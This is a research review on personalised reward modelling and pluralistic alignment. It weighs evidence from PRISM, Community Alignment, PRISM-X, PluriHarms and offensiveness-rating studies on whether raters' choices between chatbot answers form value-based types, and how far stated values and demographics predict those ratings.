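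Small differences between two answers help only a little in telling people's preferences apart. Suppose one person gives faith a weight of 1 and another gives it −1. If two answers differ by only 0.2 units of faith and are otherwise equal, the first person picks the more religious answer 55% of the time and the second picks it 45% of the time. As calculated earlier, it then takes about 150 comparisons to tell which of the two weights someone has.

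Language models tend to produce answers that express similar values. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers to the everyday prompts from each of several models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't reliably produce more varied values.

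They report that 21 leading models, when answering in English, match only 41% of people's scores on the two dimensions. This figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because a model's score averages its answers to all the relevant prompts, while a person's score may be based on only three choices. People would therefore look more varied than models even if they weren't.

### Sampling answers that differ

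The remedy in Community Alignment is to have one model write several answers together. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because if one answer takes a religious view, the others are less likely to. The method raised the share of answer sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values from 30% to 53%.

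To test whether it also helps models learn preferences, they replaced human raters with GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closest to a given value. They applied this artificial rater to three sets of answers to PRISM prompts and trained Llama models on its choices. The table covers an 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a chatbot using preference pairs without a separate reward model. It shows how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original, according to the same artificial rater. A figure of 50% means training made no difference.

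| Value the rater preferred | One model, independent answers | 21 models (original PRISM answers) | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods can't learn these preferences from PRISM's answers, but the table suggests that the methods do learn them weakly, at least for self-expression and survival values. The new sampling method also didn't do better in every test. When the researchers showed the same model ten examples instead of training it, negatively correlated answers worked worse than PRISM's for survival values (43% against 49%).

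Unlike real people, the artificial rater applied one fixed value to every choice. If training on PRISM's answers can barely pick up even such a consistent preference, a study that finds no value-based types in PRISM has not shown that there are none.

Negatively correlated sampling has its own drawbacks. It can't reveal a preference for a value that the model leaves out of its answers. Because the answers are designed to differ in values, raters may also disagree about values more than they would when rating a chatbot's usual answers. A preference type found in Community Alignment could therefore be real but rarely matter in ordinary use.

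### A slope and an offset for each rater

PRISM raters gave scores as well as choices, and their scores reveal large differences in rating style. Raj measured these with PEBS, short for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage". The first step is to train one shared reward model on everybody's preference pairs. The second is to fit a straight line for each rater that converts the reward model's output into that person's scores:

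$$s_{ui} = \alpha_u\, r(x_i) + \beta_u + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here s_ui is the score that rater u gave to answer i, and r(x_i) is the reward model's output for that answer. The slope α_u is how many points u's scores rise when the output rises by 1. The offset β_u is u's baseline, and ε_ui is the residual. A rater with a high offset is generous to all answers, and a rater with a steep slope uses more of the scale.

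A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so the third step moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average. For the offset,

$$\hat\beta_u^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_u \hat\beta_u + (1-\omega_u)\,\bar\beta, \qquad \omega_u = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_u}$$

where β̄ is the average offset, τ² is the variance of true offsets between people, and V_u is the error variance of u's own estimate. In PRISM, τ² is about 116 and V_u is about 552 divided by the number of scores. Take a rater whose fitted offset is 20 points above average. If it comes from six scores, the method reduces it to 11 points above average. If it comes from 46 scores, about the mean for PRISM, it becomes 18.

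Raj tested the method on held-out scores from 1,394 raters. With one line shared by all raters, the typical error (root mean square) was 25.52 points on the 100-point scale. Separate lines for each rater reduced it to 23.73 without shrinkage and 23.33 with shrinkage, the latter 8.58% below the shared line's error. Predictions improved for 72% of raters and got worse for the rest. The method did worse than the shared line with three ratings per person and needed five to do better.

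Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% on their own, compared with 0.74% for the slopes. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs so that they carried no information about the answers, as expected if the offsets measure how generously a person rates.

The improvement was smaller, at 5.88%, when the test scores came from conversations that the method hadn't seen. Scores within a conversation share a prompt and perhaps a mood, so part of a person's offset may reflect the conversation. People who ask difficult questions may also get worse answers and therefore have a low offset. But there was a similar improvement of 9.66% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, so differences in what people rated can't fully explain the improvement.

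### Demographics explain almost none of the style

Raj tested the slopes and offsets against age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests (η² = 0.018). If there were equal numbers of men and women, their average baselines would differ by about 3 points, compared with a standard deviation between individuals of about 11 points. Knowing only a rater's gender would reduce the prediction error by about 0.2%, compared with 8.58% for personal slopes and offsets.

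The sample was large enough for the other results to be informative. A two-value attribute that explained 1% of the variance would have had about an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, and a multi-category attribute that explained 2% would very probably have passed. The test of political orientation is harder to interpret because Kirk and colleagues list no question about politics among PRISM's demographic questions.

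### Why style can't change a choice

Suppose the reward model gives two answers the outputs r₁ and r₂. For a rater with slope α and offset β, the predicted difference in scores is

$$(\alpha r_1 + \beta) - (\alpha r_2 + \beta) = \alpha\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

The offset cancels. If α is positive, the difference has the same sign as r₁ − r₂, so every such rater prefers the same answer.

In PRISM, only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, so the method predicted the same share of held-out choices correctly as the shared line, 68.34%. A larger slope α still makes predictions more confident, because it multiplies the difference and moves the Bradley-Terry probability further from 50%.

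PEBS thus assumes that raters agree on which answer is better, except for those with a negative slope, so it can't reveal types of rater with opposite preferences. Suppose one person always prefers religious answers and another always prefers secular ones. If both also prefer clear answers to confused ones, and the reward model scores clear answers higher, both will have positive slopes. PEBS will then predict the same choices for both, including choices between religious and secular answers.

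The slopes might contain some information about values. A rater could have a shallow slope because they use a narrow part of the scale, or because they care about things that the reward model ignores. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to "between-rater value differences" rather than to noise, and suggests that cultural values may explain some of what demographics don't. The estimates indicate that slopes differ between people, but not whether scale use or values cause the difference. The study shows that people differ considerably in rating style and that the recorded demographics explain almost none of this variation, but it is not evidence of types with opposed preferences.

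## For choices between chatbot answers, does a person's history predict better than group labels?

A language model that hasn't been trained on a dataset predicts people's choices better from their past choices than from their demographics. However, a reward model trained on everyone's choices predicts better still, and adding information about the individual improves its predictions slightly or not at all.

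### Past choices and demographics in a prompt

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind Community Alignment, made the most direct comparison in *P-GenRM*. They showed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a PRISM prompt with two answers and asked which one the rater had preferred. They also trained several reward models, including a "pooled" one that learns from all raters and receives no information about the individual.

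| Model | Information about the rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no training on PRISM | None | 52.0% |
| Llama, no training on PRISM | Demographics | 53.0% |
| Llama, no training on PRISM | Past choices | 56.2% |
| Pooled reward model | None | 63.3% |
| Reward model with personas | Description written from past choices | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | Past choices | 65.3% |

The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the gain from demographics could be chance, while the gain from past choices is clear. A 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, gaining 0.2 points from demographics and 3.1 from past choices. But some of the gain from past choices may not be specific to the individual. For example, an untrained model could learn from anyone's choices that people dislike refusals. Giving the model another rater's history would show how much of the gain is personal.

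The raters in this test were not typical, either, because the benchmark's source, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), filtered PRISM for raters whose choices looked suitable for personalisation. History should therefore help less in the full dataset. Even on the filtered data, SynthesizeMe's descriptions of raters improved trained reward models only slightly in the original paper, and not at all in the table above.

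P-GenRM takes a rater's past choices and generates a description of the person and a weighted list of criteria for the current question, then scores both answers against the criteria. Of the models in the table that use information about the rater, only P-GenRM beats the pooled model. It leads by 2 points, which is about two and a half standard errors. But P-GenRM also generates written reasoning before it scores an answer, and the pooled model doesn't. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested versions without particular stages of training, but not a version without the rater's history, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from that history.

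### Separating shared from personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues designed their model, Reward Basis Decomposition, so that they could remove what it had learned about individuals and see what was lost. As described earlier, an answer's score for rater u is the dot product of the rater's direction, V(w̄ + δ_u), and a list of numbers for the prompt and answer, e(x,y). An existing reward model, Skywork, produces this list, which has 4,096 numbers. Eldagla and colleagues kept Skywork fixed and trained only the shared directions V, the shared weights w̄ and the personal terms δ_u. If Δ is the difference between e for the preferred answer and e for the other one, training minimises

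$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u}\sum_{\Delta \in D_u} \log \sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)\big) + \lambda_{\text{pop}}\|V\bar{w}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u \|V\delta_u\|^2$$

D_u is the set of rater u's pairs, D is the set of all pairs, and N is the number of raters. The last term penalises large personal deviations, so δ_u stays near zero unless rater u's choices support a larger value. Setting every δ_u to zero after training gives a single model for all raters.

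The Community Alignment analysis used 200 English-language raters with a median of 225 pairs each, or about 75 choices, since each choice among four answers yields three pairs. The model predicted held-out choices with about 67% accuracy, 3 percentage points better than Skywork alone. The shared term accounted for all of this improvement. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point. The ± covers variation between repeated runs, not between samples of raters.

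Personal terms still made no difference when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on them, so the penalty doesn't explain the result. The terms also didn't help for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

The researchers then trained the shared parts on 140 raters, froze them, and fitted only δ_u for each of the 60 others.

| Pairs from the new rater | Shared term only | With personal term | Difference |
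|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The personal term made predictions worse on average at every size, though most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Five pairs amount to only about two choices, so the term mostly fits noise.

The model's estimate of what people generally prefer also held up well for people it wasn't trained on. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters into two halves and trained a shared direction on each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction, within 0.2 points. The shared direction leaned slightly towards answers that sounded confident, helpful and fluent. A preference for length doesn't explain this, since people chose the answer with more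 words only 50.8% of the time.

### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A null result is informative only if the method can find personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues first tested their method on 60 artificial raters, each of whom liked some features of answers and disliked others. A single shared direction predicted their choices with 52% accuracy, and each rater's own direction with 91%. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. In PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was about zero.

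The artificial raters were much easier to predict than real people. Each supplied about 240 pairs, always chose according to fixed preferences, and never had to decide between two almost equally good answers. Even so, the method matched only about half of them to their own preferences rather than someone else's.

In a more realistic test, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM. They divided the raters into two groups and altered the numbers that represent the answers, so that one group always preferred more of a certain feature and the other always preferred less. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.54 without the planted preference. The method also assigned 99% of raters to the correct group.

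However, the planted preference was very strong. Even in the weakest version, the two answers in a pair differed along the chosen direction by half the typical distance between answers. This is about 32 times the normal difference along a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is about one sixty-fourth of the typical distance. The test shows that the method would have found two large, sharply opposed types, but it might have missed a preference a few times weaker.

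### The error in LoRe

Eldagla and colleagues developed their method from LoRe, whose published accuracies were much higher. They traced the gap to an error in LoRe's released data-preparation code, which stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, and a model could pick the preferred answer every time by choosing the one without brackets.

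Testing on held-out data didn't expose the error because that data contained the brackets too. Correcting the format cut held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to 0.59, no better than the unpersonalised model that LoRe starts from. Eldagla and colleagues say correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that this error explains the discrepancy.

The error would also have hidden any preference types in the data. All of LoRe's reward directions converged on the one that detects brackets, so every rater appeared to have the same preference.

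They also found that the code loaded the wrong part of the original reward model. LoRe is supposed to keep its directions close to the one that model uses to score answers, but the code took a column from an unrelated internal layer.

### Simulated raters and missing baselines

Some studies report large gains from personalisation on PRISM, but their raters or baselines make the gains hard to interpret. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which, like LoRe, gives each rater weights over shared reward functions. It chooses each question for a new user to reveal as much as possible about that user's weights. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted preferences 10% to 15% better than a single shared reward model. The test was strict in that both the users and the prompts were new.

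But Shenfeld and colleagues used preferences from a language model playing PRISM's raters, not from the raters themselves. PReF needs many people to judge the same answers, and PRISM's raters each wrote their own prompts, so the model provided 50 preferences per prompt. If simulated raters act out short written profiles, their choices will be easier to explain with a few weights than real people's choices.

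PReF was also tested on 28 volunteers, with reward functions learned from other simulated data. After each volunteer made 15 choices, PReF adapted GPT-4o's answers to that person. In the next 15 comparisons, volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is evidence from real people, but most of them might have liked the same changes. Showing each volunteer answers adapted to someone else would have tested this.

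Another positive result comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*. Their method scores answers on about 40 attributes, such as "emotional" or "concise", without any training. For each attribute, it compares how likely a small language model is to write the answer with and without an instruction to be, say, an emotional assistant:

$$\text{score}_i(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{instruction to have attribute } i)}{p(y \mid x, \text{neutral instruction})}$$

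Drift gives an attribute a high weight for a person if the answers they chose score higher on it than those they rejected. For six PRISM raters with more than 50 pairs each, Drift could predict choices from 40 examples, while ordinary reward models trained on the same 40 were close to chance.

Drift was not compared with a model trained on other people's choices. One of the six raters had a high weight for "concise" and low weights for "old-fashioned" and "exclamatory", but most PRISM raters may share those preferences. Predicting each rater's choices from the average weights of many other raters would show whether Drift had learned about the person or about people in general.

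### PRISM-X

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years to try models trained on their earlier ratings. The study measures whether people like a personalised model's answers, rather than whether a model can predict their choices.

Each person compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained the pooled model on all PRISM preferences. They trained the personalised model on the same preferences, but also gave it ten learned vectors per person, placed before the prompt. Each person's vectors are a weighted blend of shared components, as in Reward Basis Decomposition, but they can affect the model's answers in non-linear ways.

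The fourth model's prompt included a written description of the participant. The description was based on demographics, and for half of the participants it also summarised their earlier conversations, choices and stated preferences.

Participants had four conversations with each model: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing. They chose the best opening answer, kept talking to all four models, then ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100.

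| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounts for about three-quarters of the personalised model's advantage over the base model. The remaining 1.46 rating points are statistically significant, but the two trained models don't differ significantly in final rankings, and their difference in opening choices is just short of significance. Both models wrote opening answers of similar length, so length probably doesn't explain the gap. Their training procedures also differed, so it would be useful to have people rate the personalised model with another participant's vectors.

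Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest that pooled training may partly personalise answers, because the prompt contains information about the person. If religious people ask more questions about faith, for example, the pooled model can learn which answers they prefer without data on their religion. Personal history would then improve predictions less in PRISM than in a dataset where everyone sees the same prompts.

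The model's answers received an average rating of 52 when its prompt described the person's demographics, and 59 when the prompt also included their history and stated preferences. Kirk, Liu and colleagues call the differences between prompting conditions minimal, but with standard errors below 1, a 7-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The base model, which had no description of the person, also averaged about 59. Describing only demographics therefore made the answers less popular, and adding history and stated preferences brought no gain over giving no description.

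This may be due to answer length rather than the model misjudging people from their demographics. Models prompted with descriptions wrote opening answers averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model, and participants preferred longer ones. When the researchers controlled for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse in choices and rankings. The researchers also caution that prompting probably works better with larger and more recent models.

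### Simulated users in PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics and what they had written about their values and ideal AI. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models much as the real participants did. When they read a participant's actual conversations, they picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they held their own conversations, they picked it only 32% of the time. Judging from the published odds, always picking the personalised model would do about as well.

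Evidence from simulated users, such as PReF's results on PRISM, can therefore be accurate on average but show little about individuals. PReF used a different simulation, so the size of its error may differ.

Real people aren't perfectly consistent, either. When participants rated and ranked the same conversations, both methods gave the same favourite 69% of the time. The reported rank correlation implies that the ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs of models. Choices between single answers may be more or less consistent, but the 98% accuracy that LoRe's code produced is far higher than these figures suggest.

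### Memorising people and learning about them

A model can also fit a person's past choices without learning anything that applies to new ones. After correction, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training pairs in Community Alignment but predicted only 61% of held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this kind of memorisation for each pair as

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

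One study trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of raters, with each subset including either all of a rater's pairs or none of them. The models received no information about the rater's identity, so the study can't show how much a personal term memorises. But it shows which other patterns could be mistaken for personal preferences.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written the answers. The models learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots and had to memorise choices that went against it. In Community Alignment, models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their topics or English proficiency. A model that improves when given education labels may therefore have learned about the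 recruitment wave rather than education.

Splitting the data in several ways would help separate these possibilities. If a personal term predicts later turns of a conversation but not the same person's other conversations, it captures information about the conversation. If it predicts those other conversations better than someone else's term does, it captures information about the person. Testing on new people would show whether the method can learn from a short history.

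### Could types work where personal terms fail?

Eldagla and colleagues got their null result with linear personal terms on one frozen reward model. Types might still improve predictions because they pool evidence across people. Suppose that two types disagree about eight features of an answer, and that raters of each type pick the side their type favours 73% of the time. A rater has made two choices about each feature. A model that estimates this rater's preference on each feature separately will predict their next choice correctly 61% of the time. A model that already includes the two types can use all 16 choices to identify the rater's type. It will identify the type correctly 97% of the time and predict the next choice correctly 72% of the time.

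Reward Basis Decomposition already gains part of this advantage, because all raters share the directions in V. If there are only two opposed types, one direction can represent the whole difference between them, and each rater needs only one number. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against two strongly opposed types than against several small types, weakly opposed types, or types whose differences aren't linear in Skywork's numbers.

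P-GenRM offers a partial test with real raters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues clustered its written analyses of people's preferences into 50 "prototypes". These differ somewhat from latent preference types because the analyses depend on the situation and one person can belong to several prototypes. P-GenRM can judge a pair of answers by averaging several scores based on the rater's own history with scores based on the histories of similar users from the same prototype.

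| Scores from own history | Scores from similar users | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 66.2% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 67.4% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.7% |

Replacing half of a rater's own scores with those of similar users improves accuracy by 0.4 points with 8 scores in total and by 0.8 points with 16, both within the margin of error. With 32 scores, it lowers accuracy by 3 points. Using only similar users' scores gives 57.7% accuracy, below the pooled reward model's 63.3%. A rater's own history therefore contains information that similar users' histories don't. Some of that information may be about the conversation rather than the person, because P-GenRM's history can include earlier turns. There was also no comparison with randomly chosen users, so the small gains may come from averaging more varied scores.

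PAL, an earlier method that describes each person as a blend of prototypes, scored 56.7% on the same data. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that PAL also did poorly with simulated users who had been given clear, opposed preferences. Its low score may reflect a weakness of the method rather than a lack of preference types.

For a better test, researchers could fit a mixture of two, four or eight reward functions to the 941 Community Alignment raters with at least 100 pairs. They would hold out whole conversations, assign each person to a type using 5 to 25 choices from the other conversations, and compare the mixture's predictions with those of the shared model and the personal terms. Using group labels to set the starting odds of each type would show how much the labels add. As a control, researchers could shuffle people among the types while keeping each type the same size.

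Studies should also report results separately for prompts on which raters disagree. Verhoeven and colleagues found tentative signs in PRISM that pairs of controversial political answers are among those that reward models predict only moderately well, even after training on them. Knowing a rater's preference type could improve predictions on these pairs, but an average over all pairs would hide the improvement.

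If types improved predictions but personal terms did not, too little data per person would probably explain the null result. If neither helped, the researchers could add artificial types of decreasing strength to the same data to find the weakest ones they would have detected.

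## Do clusters match the values people report?

People's stated values are most closely linked to their ratings when the value questions and the rated texts concern the same subject, such as racism. General moral questionnaires explain little of how people rate a mixed set of comments. The evidence is indirect, because the main studies start with people's stated values and look for differences in their ratings, rather than learning types from ratings and then checking whether members of a type report similar values.

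### Three meanings of "values"

Some researchers use "values" to mean scores on a questionnaire. Others mean what people write about themselves, such as the short statements of guiding principles that PRISM raters wrote before Kirk, Liu and colleagues personalised models for them. The word can also mean what a model infers people value from their ratings, as in value profiles.

Researchers can check a learned type independently only against questionnaire scores and self-descriptions, because these come from outside the ratings. If a language model reads the ratings of a cluster of strict raters and writes that they care about respect, the description will fit those ratings even if the raters were strict because they misread the scale.

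Questionnaires aren't a perfect check either. Some people pick high numbers on any scale, so their questionnaire scores and their ratings can rise together for reasons unrelated to values. Reading 40 offensive comments may also change how someone answers moral questions just afterward.

### Beliefs about racism

The strongest link between ratings and reported values comes from an older study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

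People with more racist beliefs rated the five anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). Racist beliefs therefore explain 33% of the variance in people's average ratings of these posts, compared with 19% for political leaning and about 3% for gender. For the posts in African American English, people with more racist beliefs gave slightly higher ratings of racism (r = 0.09).

These correlations indicate how well a cluster could match a belief. Suppose an algorithm divided the participants into a strict half and a lenient half by their ratings of the anti-Black posts. If beliefs and ratings follow bell curves, someone's racist-beliefs score would predict their half correctly about 69% of the time. For the posts in African American English, the score would be right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

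The link also appeared in a second study with 173 people and 571 posts from existing datasets. In both studies, the questions and the anti-Black posts were about the same subject, so the results don't show that broader values would predict ratings as well.

### Clusters from a moral questionnaire

The most common measure of broader values in this literature is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on the theory that moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns, called foundations. The 30-question version covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its questions ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding right and wrong, and the rest ask for agreement with a statement. A newer version, MFQ-2, has 36 statements and splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). One of its statements about care is "Everyone should try to comfort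 people who are going through something hard".

*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), a study of the moral foundations of canceling, used the 30-question version to cluster 57 people (30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers). Each person had a score for each of five foundations, and an algorithm repeatedly merged the most similar people and clusters. Three measures of cluster quality supported stopping at two clusters, with 41 and 16 members. The smaller cluster scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, which concern duties to a group.

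The clusters had little connection to demographics. The smaller one contained 32% of the women and 20% of the men, and 28% of both Generation Y and Generation Z. It included 37% of the students but only 12% of the activists, a difference that Lo, Araque and colleagues find interesting. Cramér's V for the three roles is 0.24, but chance would give about 0.17 with so few people.

Participants rated YouTube comments about six celebrities in public controversies, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). The table shows the average ratings.

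| Comments about | Cluster of 41 | Cluster of 16 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 2.07 |

The two clusters had the same overall average, but their ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. Lo, Araque and colleagues conclude that morality drives disagreement about specific celebrities more than gender or role does. The averages don't support this for gender, since the typical gap across the six celebrities is 0.12 points both between the moral clusters and between men and women.

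Even the significant differences are uncertain. The tests compared individual labels, but each person supplied about 35 labels per celebrity, so the tests probably overstate the evidence. Judging by the numbers of raters and comments, there were also about ten separate sets of comments, each rated by roughly six people. The smaller cluster would have one or two members per set, so some of its differences may come from which comments its members saw. Lo, Araque and colleagues did not test whether the clusters predict held-out ratings.

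The moral clusters in *D3CODE* show a similar pattern in a much larger pool of raters. Davani and colleagues grouped the raters into six clusters by their MFQ-2 scores. For each cluster, they calculated the ratio of agreement on offensiveness among its members to agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

The ratio ranged from 0.75 to 1.46 for the moral clusters and from 1.00 to 1.36 for the study's eight world regions. After correction for multiple tests, it was significantly above 1 for one moral cluster and three regions. Members of another moral cluster agreed significantly less with one another than with outsiders. People with similar moral scores therefore didn't usually rate alike, and region predicted agreement more consistently.

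These clusters may partly reflect how readily people agree with questionnaire items in general. Members of one cluster agreed most with all six foundations, while members of another agreed least with almost all of them. Subtracting each person's average score before clustering would correct for this and group people by the foundations they rank highest.

### What moral scores add to country

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) used regression on the same data to separate the effects of moral values from those of country. At least three people from every region rated each set of 35 comments, so regional differences can't come from regions rating different comments. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

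They split each person's care score into a national average and a personal deviation:

$$\text{Care}_i = \text{Care}_{c} + (\text{Care}_i - \text{Care}_{c})$$

People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Both results are statistically significant, so moral scores add information even when country is known.

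Care scores explain little of how people's ratings differ. Ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even if care scores within a country had a standard deviation of 1 point, which is generous because most people score high, they would explain about 1% of the variance in ratings and 3% of the differences between individuals. If an algorithm divided people into a strict half and a lenient half, a person's care score would predict their half correctly about 55% of the time.

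Davani and colleagues also conclude that personal scores matter more than national averages, but the evidence for this is weak. The coefficient for national averages in care was larger, at 0.27. It wasn't significant (p = 0.087), but an estimate based on 21 countries is bound to be imprecise.

Davani and colleagues also claim that care and purity partly explain why regions differ in their offensiveness ratings. Regions with higher scores on these foundations tended to give higher ratings, and a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, found small but significant effects. The same pattern could arise if people in some regions choose higher numbers on every scale. In the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, people with higher care scores instead gave lower ratings. Davani and colleagues suspect that the Chinese sample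 is responsible.

### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured more traits than the other studies. Before rating how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, its 100 American participants answered questions about moral foundations, life values, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The researchers condensed the answers into three factors. One contrasts power and authority with concern for others' welfare; another combines empathy, openness and concern about harm; and the third contrasts tradition with pleasure and excitement.

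People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. More educated people, men and liberals gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion were not significant predictors on their own. Together, demographics and the three factors explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% in a separate model. Some of those features are "values" that a language model labelled as relevant to the prompt, not the raters' own values.

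Li and colleagues correctly point out that rater traits can't explain much of the variation because most of it is between prompts, but the 2.3% could still be due to chance. Suppose differences between people's average ratings make up 15% of the variance, which is plausible given how much personal slopes and offsets helped Raj predict the same data. With 100 people, 13 traits unrelated to harm ratings would explain about 13% of those differences by chance, or 2% of all the variance. The regression also overstates the traits' significance because it accounted for repeated ratings of the same prompt but not for repeated ratings by the same person.

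A person's past ratings helped GPT-4.1 predict their other ratings. When given 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when given the group's average ratings for those 100 prompts. Giving it questionnaire scores instead would show how much stated values can help predict the same ratings.

Researchers could also use PluriHarms to test directly whether types match stated values. They could cluster the 100 people by their ratings of some prompts, compare the clusters' questionnaire scores, and test predictions on the remaining prompts. With two clusters of 50, they would have about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in a moral score.

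### Stated preferences in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to show where people's ratings depart from the preferences they state in advance. Kim and colleagues tested this briefly by giving GPT-4-turbo the raters' self-descriptions and stated preferences. It predicted individual choices with about 57% accuracy. They suggest that people may not be able to express all their preferences, or that stated preferences may conflict with actual choices. But GPT-4-turbo might reach a similar accuracy without this information, by picking answers that most people like. Kim and colleagues also say that their analysis is not comprehensive.

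*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes a more direct test. Before their conversations, PRISM raters scored the importance of eight attributes of an answer, such as being factual, from 0 to 100. The study compares these priorities with the scores that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 opening answers. It compares answers to the same prompt, so differences in what people ask about can't produce the result.

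For one attribute, such a comparison can take this form:

$$s_{ui} = c_u + (b + g\,p_u)\,f_i + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here s_ui is the score that rater u gave to answer i, c_u is a baseline for the conversation, f_i is how factual the answer is, and p_u is how important u said factual answers are. If b is positive and g is zero, people reward factual answers regardless of what they said beforehand. Their stated priorities could then match their ratings on average without predicting how individuals differ. People who say they care more about factual answers also reward them more only if g is positive.

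### Why stated values and ratings diverge

Questionnaires measure agreement with general principles, while ratings depend on how people apply those principles to a case. Two people can agree that everyone should comfort those who are struggling, yet disagree about a harsh comment on a man accused of sexual assault, perhaps because one is thinking of the man and the other of his accusers. Instructions can also weaken the influence of values on ratings. Davani and colleagues found that regional differences were somewhat smaller among people who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

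Unreliable measurement weakens the link further. If R_v is the reliability of the value score and R_s is the reliability of a person's average rating, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_v R_s}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that isn't noise. Suppose the true correlation between a value and the average rating is 0.5, and the average rating has a reliability of 0.8. If a single question measures the value with a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.24. With six such questions, the reliability of the value score rises to 0.72 and the observed correlation to 0.38. The second study by Sap and colleagues measured each attitude with one question, so its correlations may understate the true ones.

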